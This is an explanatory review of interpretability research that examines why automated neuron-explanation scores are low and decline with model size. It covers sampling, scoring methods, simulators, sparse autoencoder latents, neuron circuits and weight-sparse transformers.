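OpenAI gave its explainer only five of 60,000 passages. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* tested how much of a neuron's role such a small sample covers in ResNet-50, an image classifier. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the model's accuracy and loss changed on each image.

| Images included, starting with those that activate the neuron most | Share of the neuron's total effect |
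|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

One neuron fired most strongly on images of snow and skiing and more weakly on images of dog-like animals. An explanation based on its top images would miss the animals completely, but it might still score well because the score gives little weight to weaker activations. Ignoring weaker activations is therefore a serious fault in the explanation but probably only a minor cause of low scores.

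Top examples also depend on the text collection. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* warns that rare patterns may be missing from it and that a neuron's range of activity can differ between datasets, citing a 2021 paper on the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues. This problem could easily grow with model size. OpenAI's collection contains about 60 examples of a feature that occurs in one passage in 1,000, which is plenty, but only about two of a feature that occurs in one passage in 30,000. In the second case, the other three top passages show whatever else makes the neuron fire slightly, so a monosemantic neuron would look polysemantic. The top passages used for scoring would have the same problem.

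Larger models probably have more neurons for rare features. In the OPT models, the number of neurons that never fired in 20 million tokens rose with model size. OpenAI's collection has only about 4 million tokens, so using it for every model could lower scores more in larger models even if every neuron had one simple meaning. Repeating the comparison with much more text would show how large the effect is.

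Scoring on a mixture of top and random passages has the opposite effect. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels to correct ones, correlation over the whole dataset dropped for 99.9% of neurons, as it should. When they used only top and random passages, the correlation dropped for only 60%.

The sample had 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random. As in the "2001" example, the mistake can usually appear only among the random inputs. If the concept occurs in a fraction p of inputs, doubling the labels gives a random input a false label with probability p, so the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs gets a false label is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵.

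| How often the concept occurs | Chance of at least one false label in 25 random inputs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Top-and-random scoring therefore penalizes broad explanations less when neurons fire more rarely. If neurons in larger models fire more rarely, as they do in OPT, this would inflate their scores and hide part of the decline.

The sampling method also matters when the correct explanation is known. Oikarinen and colleagues collected neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and tested whether each scoring method ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0, correlation over the whole dataset averaged 0.88 and top-and-random correlation averaged 0.66.

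### One phrase for several meanings

PRISM gives each neuron five descriptions. It selects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, converts them into vectors that represent their meaning, and uses these to sort the excerpts into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes what the 20 most activating excerpts in each cluster have in common. For a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had labelled as possibly monosemantic, PRISM's descriptions include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

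To score a description, a language model writes text that fits it. The score is the probability that this text activates the neuron more than a control passage does, so chance level is 0.5. The researchers also scored descriptions taken from other neurons as a check.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Correct neuron | Random descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
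| OpenAI's single explanation | 0.64 | not tested |

The jump from 0.64 for OpenAI's explanation to 0.85 for PRISM's best of five overstates the gain, because picking the best of five descriptions raises the score by luck. Even the best of five random descriptions scored 0.65. Compared with chance, OpenAI's explanation scored about 0.12 higher than a single random description, and PRISM's best scored 0.20 higher than the best of five random ones. The average PRISM description is no better than OpenAI's.

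This score also does not measure whether the five descriptions together cover the neuron's activity. A description of just one of the neuron's meanings can get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a closely related score often barely changed when they deleted half of the correct labels. So PRISM is evidence that several good descriptions can fit a neuron's activity, but it doesn't show how much a single phrase leaves out.

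Liu and colleagues' method, NeuronScope, uses correlation. GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of a neuron's top passages and splits them into single conditions, such as "fires on the '#' that starts a comment". NeuronScope clusters similar conditions and keeps one from each cluster. GPT-4o then revises each explanation for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round for a simulator to score.

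The main experiment compares the full method with a version that leaves out the revision. Averaged over the four layers tested in each model, the results were:

| Model | Parameters | Meanings per neuron | Score without revision | Score with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

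Both versions split the neuron's meanings, so the gain of 0.05 to 0.10 comes from revision, and the experiment does not show how much splitting helps. Liu and colleagues compare their descriptions with another team's single descriptions only by showing examples side by side.

The largest model has the most meanings per neuron and the lowest scores, as we would expect if larger models had more polysemantic neurons. The scores of PRISM's best descriptions show a similar drop, from 0.85 in GPT-2 XL to 0.71 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But these models come from different families. NeuronScope also used only the 200 neurons per layer that fire most often, and counted meanings in GPT-4o's explanations rather than in the neurons' activity. Qwen3 has twice as many parameters as Gemma 2 but no more meanings per neuron.

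Explanations are limited to one phrase at every model size, but under the 1/√k rule this limit lowers scores more when neurons have more meanings. A method that described all the meanings would avoid this loss. The limit can therefore contribute to the decline in scores only if polysemanticity also rises with model size, so it is not an alternative to that cause.

### Weak explainers and simulators

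Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI's scores improved only slowly with larger explainers. The format of the examples given to an explainer can matter as much as the explainer's size. Lee and colleagues replaced OpenAI's list of tokens and activations with a format they called Summary, which gives the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. They scored both formats with the same simulator on random neurons in GPT-2 XL.

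| Explainer | OpenAI's format | Summary format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 |

The simpler format raised GPT-3.5's score by about 30%, to the same level as GPT-4's. It made no significant difference to GPT-4's score, which suggests that OpenAI's format did not lower the scores of its own explainer, GPT-4.

Five of the paper's authors also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. With OpenAI's format, GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.4, although explanations of neurons chosen the same way had an average explanation score of only 0.23. The raters judged the explanations against displays of each neuron's activity, and were probably lenient about errors that would lower a correlation. The simulator may also have made poor predictions from good explanations.

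In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved both the explainer and the simulator. They described all 458,752 neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave each neuron one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones, because neurons in the model's gated MLP can also have strongly negative activations.

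They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. A simulator scored these on new passages, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like the highest-scoring ones. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 descriptions for each neuron in each direction, and they kept the best. They also fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 as the simulator, training it to predict activations directly from a description and a passage.

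For comparison, a human expert described 100 neurons, trying about three descriptions for each. The expert could see the simulator's scores and revise the descriptions accordingly.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 with instructions only, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Replacing the simulator changed the score by more than 0.2, while replacing the human explainer with the automated one changed it by about 0.05. So a large part of a low score can come from a simulator that applies a reasonable description badly. In Chen's test with OpenAI's explanations, average scores also varied with the simulator, from 0.125 to 0.197.

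Choi and colleagues caution that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between descriptions and activity that a person could not follow. But fine-tuning improved the scores of human descriptions almost as much as those of the explainer's descriptions, which suggests that the simulator did not mainly learn the explainer's peculiar wording. It may still have learned general patterns in the activity of Llama's neurons, such as how strongly they tend to fire on the first token of a word. This would raise the scores without making any description more accurate.

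Neurons that scored low with the automated explainer also tended to score low with the human expert, so a better explainer alone would probably not fix the low scores. Generating more candidate explanations raised the average best score along a power law that levels off. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered its scores, perhaps because the candidates became less varied.

Choi and colleagues quote an average of 0.151 for OpenAI's original scores. Their own averages, 0.38 and 0.61, come from a model about five times as large as GPT-2 XL, so a better method can easily outweigh that increase in size. But the two studies differ in several other ways. Choi and colleagues chose their examples from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, which would make rare features less of a problem. They also scored descriptions on 20 top passages and 5 random ones instead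 of equal numbers of each.

Their results for individual layers weaken OpenAI's guess about depth. In Llama 3.1, the average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. The same pattern appeared with three versions of the explainer. The steady fall with depth in GPT-2 XL therefore doesn't occur in all language models, and it could come from either the model or the method.

A weak explainer might do more damage when the subject model is larger, but an explainer apparently doesn't need to be larger than the subject model. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to explain its own neurons, and it scored slightly better than a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4 could probably understand the concepts in GPT-2 XL, since it may have had more than a thousand times as many parameters.

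The simulator is a more plausible cause. It can easily predict when a neuron fires if the neuron responds to the word "school", but it must track context if the neuron depends on earlier text. If neurons in larger models depend more on context, the same simulator will make more mistakes. This fault in the method would appear only because the features had become more abstract.

### Similar scores for untrained models

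Scores can also be high when a model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models of five sizes (70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) with versions whose weights were random. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each version, had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 latents from each autoencoder, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

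In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. In a control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores for this control were close to guessing. Explanations therefore need some regularity in the input to score above chance, but they do not need a trained model.

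A random network can still respond consistently to individual words, because each word starts with the same vector every time and random layers partly preserve the differences between words. In the random versions, some latents fired mainly on "trainers", "papers" or "tasks", which are easy to describe. The team calculated how evenly each latent's activity was spread over different tokens in its top examples. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained models had many latents that responded to varied tokens and still had accurate explanations.

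The scores also rose with model size in every version, including the random ones, except the control. Heap and colleagues suspect this happened because their autoencoders grew with the models. Each autoencoder had 64 latents for every residual coordinate, or about 33,000 for Pythia-70M and 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B. With more latents, each one can be more specific and easier to explain. A trend in explanation scores across model sizes could therefore come from how researchers set up the measurement.

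These results concern autoencoder latents and a different score, so they do not show that OpenAI's neuron scores would be similar in random models. As a control, researchers could explain and score neurons in the trained and untrained Pythia models at each size, since EleutherAI has published both. If scores fell just as steeply with size in the untrained models, the decline could not be due to anything that larger models learn.

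### How much the faults can account for

Faults in the explanations and scores probably account for much of why the scores are low. OpenAI's average of 0.15 is 0.85 short of a perfect score. Choi and colleagues closed about a quarter of that gap with a prompted simulator and just over half with a fine-tuned one. This is a rough estimate because they studied a different model with different passages, and some of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage may not reflect better descriptions. But even their best average is about 0.4 short of a perfect score, and neither the automated explainer nor the human expert could close that gap with short descriptions.

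There is much less evidence that these faults explain the decline in scores. The small text collection is the best candidate, because it could lower scores in larger models even if their neurons were no more mixed or abstract. Limiting explanations to a single phrase and using a weak simulator would make the decline steeper, but mainly if neurons were also gaining meanings or becoming more dependent on context. High scores for wrong explanations are more likely to hide a decline than to cause one.

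NeuronScope comes closest to a direct test. Neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model scored 23% lower than those in the 2-billion-parameter model before the explanations were revised, and 26% lower afterward. The better explanations raised both scores without narrowing the gap, as the r = d × e calculation predicts if the larger model's neurons are themselves harder to describe. However, the two models come from different families, so the gap may have nothing to do with size. Revision also fixes only one of the faults. On current evidence, the faults could account for anywhere from almost none of the decline to a substantial part of it.

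## Whether the single neuron is the wrong unit to explain

Explanation scores could fall with model size even if larger models were no harder to understand. A model might represent interpretable features as combinations of neurons, leaving individual neurons without clear meanings. Low neuron scores would then mean that researchers had been explaining the wrong unit.

Adding neurons together can isolate a feature that none of them isolates alone. Suppose ten neurons all fire on French text, and each also fires on one feature of its own. If the features are equally common and never occur together, the explanation "French text" scores about 0.71 on each neuron. The sum of the ten is ten times as active on French text as on any other feature, so the same explanation scores √(10/11), or about 0.95, on the sum.

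### Searching for explainable directions

A weighted sum of neurons corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. OpenAI searched for directions of this kind in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 6,400 neurons. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search started with random weights and alternated between two steps. In the first, the explainer wrote an explanation of the current direction and the simulator predicted activity from it, exactly as for a neuron. In the second, the researchers kept those predictions fixed and adjusted the weights to raise the score

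$$r(\theta) = \text{corr}\Big(\sum_i \theta_i m_i,\; \hat a\Big)$$

Here θ_i is the weight on neuron i, m_i is that neuron's activation and â is the simulator's prediction. With â fixed, the score depends smoothly on the weights, so its gradient can be used to adjust them without differentiating through GPT-4.

For example, a random direction might happen to activate slightly more on legal text than on other text. If the explainer labels it "legal text", the second step gives more weight to neurons that are active in legal passages and less to the others. The direction then fits the explanation better, and the next explanation can be more precise, whereas with a single neuron only the explanation can change.

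The directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. That average is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons.

The comparison favours the directions, because OpenAI optimised them to score well and left the neurons unchanged. Even without optimisation, about 1.5% of neurons score at least as well as the average optimised direction. Adjusting 6,400 weights was bound to improve the score somewhat, but a rise this large does show that the layer contains directions that short phrases describe well.

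That does not show that the model uses them. A layer's activity carries a lot of information about the text, so a direction may track legal text even if no later layer uses it. The search could also leave most of what the layer does unexplained, because many runs could end at variations on a few easy topics. The 6,400 neurons, by contrast, account for all of the layer's output, including the parts that are hard to describe.

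### Latents compared with neurons

Sparse autoencoders are less open to these objections, because their training does not involve explanations and has to account for the layer's activity as a whole. An autoencoder approximates the vector of neuron activations as

$$m \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

where each d_j is a fixed direction and f_j, which is never negative, is the activation of latent j. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the latents' activations, so only a few latents are active at a time. There are usually many more latents than neurons.

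Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Someone studying neurons would probably have missed this feature, because only one neuron had any Arabic script among its top 20 examples, and only in one of them. The latent's direction gives substantial weight to 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity most resembles the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An autoencoder trained on a second model with different random starting weights had a nearly identical latent (correlation 0.91).

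To compare typical units, one author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The examples came from evenly spaced levels of activity, which avoids the reliance on top examples that weakened Anthropic's earlier SoLU ratings. The ratings covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the unit's activity and its effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

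The comparison used only 162 units and one rater. The team also left out 460 latents that fired extremely rarely or never, which may have favored the latents somewhat. But the difference is large, and latents also did better in automated tests. Anthropic's Claude wrote explanations for both kinds of unit and used them to predict the units' activity, which it did significantly better for latents. When it used the explanations to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

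This model is about as small as a transformer can be, yet at least half of the rated neurons were unexplainable. Mixed neurons therefore occur in small models as well as large ones.

### Scores in models with billions of parameters

Paulo and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their scores, fuzzing and detection, require every unit to be either on or off at each token. This suits latents, but neurons in these models are rarely exactly zero, so the team counted only the most active neurons at each token as on. "Top 32 neurons" means the 32 with the highest activations in the layer at that token. A Llama layer has 14,336 neurons, so with this cutoff the average neuron is on for about one token in 450.

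| Units | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of an autoencoder with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
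| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama, 262,000 latents from MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama, 262,000 latents from the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The Llama neurons scored barely above chance (0.5) and no higher than latents with random weights. Keeping fewer neurons per token raised scores slightly in Gemma, which suggests that weak activity makes neurons harder to explain.

These scores are surprisingly low, since Transluce's descriptions of neurons in a Llama model of the same size had an average correlation of up to 0.61. The two methods treat weak activations differently. Paulo and colleagues drew the same number of examples from each tenth of a unit's range of activity, so the weakest activations counted as much as the strongest, whereas Transluce's scores depend mostly on strong activations. A neuron that responds to one thing when it fires strongly but to several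 when it fires weakly would do well on Transluce's test and badly on Paulo and colleagues' test.

Fuzzing and detection are also imperfect substitutes for the explanation score. Across 600 latents, the rank correlation with the explanation score was 0.70 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. One latent, described as responding to web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address was easy, but the simulator failed to predict which parts of the address would activate the latent.

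Some of the latents' advantage may come from their number. The autoencoders for Llama have about 18 times as many latents as a layer has neurons, so each latent can cover something narrower. Gemma's larger autoencoder also scored higher than its smaller one. But number alone can't explain the gap, because even the smaller autoencoder scored much higher than the neurons, and the latents with random weights scored badly despite being numerous.

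The latents' scores were lower in early layers and roughly constant after that, while neuron scores in GPT-2 XL fell steadily with depth. These two trends come from different models and different scores. If the same contrast held within one model, it would suggest that later layers still have explainable features but that these features are spread over more neurons.

### Do latents stay explainable as models grow?

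If the neuron is the wrong unit to explain, latents should remain easy to explain as models get larger, while neurons get harder. Bricken and colleagues studied one tiny architecture, and Paulo and colleagues used two models of similar size, so neither team tested this. In the random-transformer study, explanation scores for latents rose with model size across the Pythia models, but they rose in untrained models too.

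A fair autoencoder size is hard to choose for this comparison. Giving larger models more latents can raise the scores by itself, as it may have done in that study. But if every model gets the same number of latents, each latent in a larger model may have to cover more features. Researchers could train autoencoders of several sizes for every Pythia model and score the neurons alongside the latents, with the untrained models as a control. If only the neurons' scores fell with model size, whatever the autoencoder size, the problem would be the use of single neurons as the unit. If the latents' scores fell too, more abstract features or a weak simulator would be more likely causes.

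### What latents leave out

A latent is part of an imperfect approximation to the model. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose 21% as much as when they set the whole MLP to zero. Their largest autoencoder, with 131,072 latents, reduced this to 5.5%. They expect a long tail of features, so each further reduction would take more and more latents. High scores for latents therefore apply only to the part of the layer that the autoencoder captures.

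Latents also split. In one of the larger autoencoders, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Their number depends partly on how many latents the researchers chose to train, so it is hard to say which set is right.

A related problem is absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. In a random sample, for example, the Arabic latent failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another latent for Arabic script fired instead. "Arabic script" is a sensible description of the first latent, but it predicts activity where there is none. An accurate description would have to list exceptions, much as the description of a polysemantic neuron has to list meanings.

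### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Arora's team looked for circuits, small sets of units that are enough for a model to perform a task. The task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

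The team measured how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, fixed every neuron outside a proposed circuit C at its average activation, and measured the preference again. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{\text{preference with only } C \text{ active} - \text{preference with no neurons active}}{\text{preference of the full model} - \text{preference with no neurons active}}$$

where an "active" neuron is one that keeps its own activation. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed and 3.8 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ran the reverse test, fixing the neurons in the circuit and leaving the others alone. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the preference should disappear.

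About 200 neurons, counting a neuron at two token positions as two, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has some 459,000 neurons. Circuits built from autoencoder latents were no smaller. Results were similar in two sizes of Gemma 2.

Earlier circuit studies found that latents were far sparser than "neurons", but their neuron baseline was the MLP's output, W_out m, rather than the activations m. Multiplying by W_out (the down-projection) mixes the neurons. If one active neuron's column of W_out is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a circuit needs one unit if measured before the down-projection and four if measured after it. The output also lacks the privileged basis that the nonlinearity gives the activations. Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way to estimate each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with latents.

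This weakens the case for latents in circuit research, but not the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, who did use the activations. A circuit of neurons also involves fewer approximations because it consists of parts of the model itself, whereas the latent circuits could include the autoencoder's error as a unit, and nobody can say what that error means.

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that are hard to describe. A neuron that fires on plural nouns, Korean text and citations could be very useful for subject-verb agreement, and the test would not reveal its other uses because the sentences contain neither Korean nor citations. The method also selects the most influential neurons for one task, so its results are weak evidence about typical neurons. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. If that feature had its own neuron at each stage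 of the computation, we might expect a circuit of far fewer than 200 neurons.

Llama's neurons can be as good as latents in circuits but barely better than chance in the scores of Paulo and colleagues because the two evaluations measure different things. Circuit experiments test whether a few neurons are enough for a task, while the scores measure whether a phrase predicts a neuron's activity across all kinds of text.

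Arora and colleagues also tried to use Transluce's descriptions to interpret a circuit. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer. One neuron was described as firing on "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling the activity of this neuron alone could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions.

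Some individual neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model are therefore both describable and important. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the team chose them for their descriptions. Some of them also fit their groups loosely. A neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

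### Training models to have clearer neurons

Developers could also train a model so that its neurons become better units of explanation. SoLU was an attempt at this that changed the activation function. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages spreading one concept over many neurons.

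They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the error below a set level, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

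The team spent about a day on each of three circuits and could predict some of the model's mistakes. In one circuit, the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long lists.

Making the sparse models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, with both lower loss and smaller circuits. OpenAI found the opposite with explanation scores in ordinary models, but a wider ordinary transformer has more connections per neuron, while a wider sparse model has fewer because the same number of connections is divided among more neurons. The result suggests that size does not inevitably make a model harder to understand, and that the number of connections per neuron may matter more.

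Gao and colleagues could not keep their sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to match the most capable models. Not all of their neurons are monosemantic, and in more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. The team suggests that a little superposition may be useful to any model, or that making models much wider might remove it. Circuit size is only a proxy for how easy neurons are to describe.

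Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents another approach. It turns a model's activations into text, because the outputs of tools such as sparse autoencoders are complex and still need interpreting.
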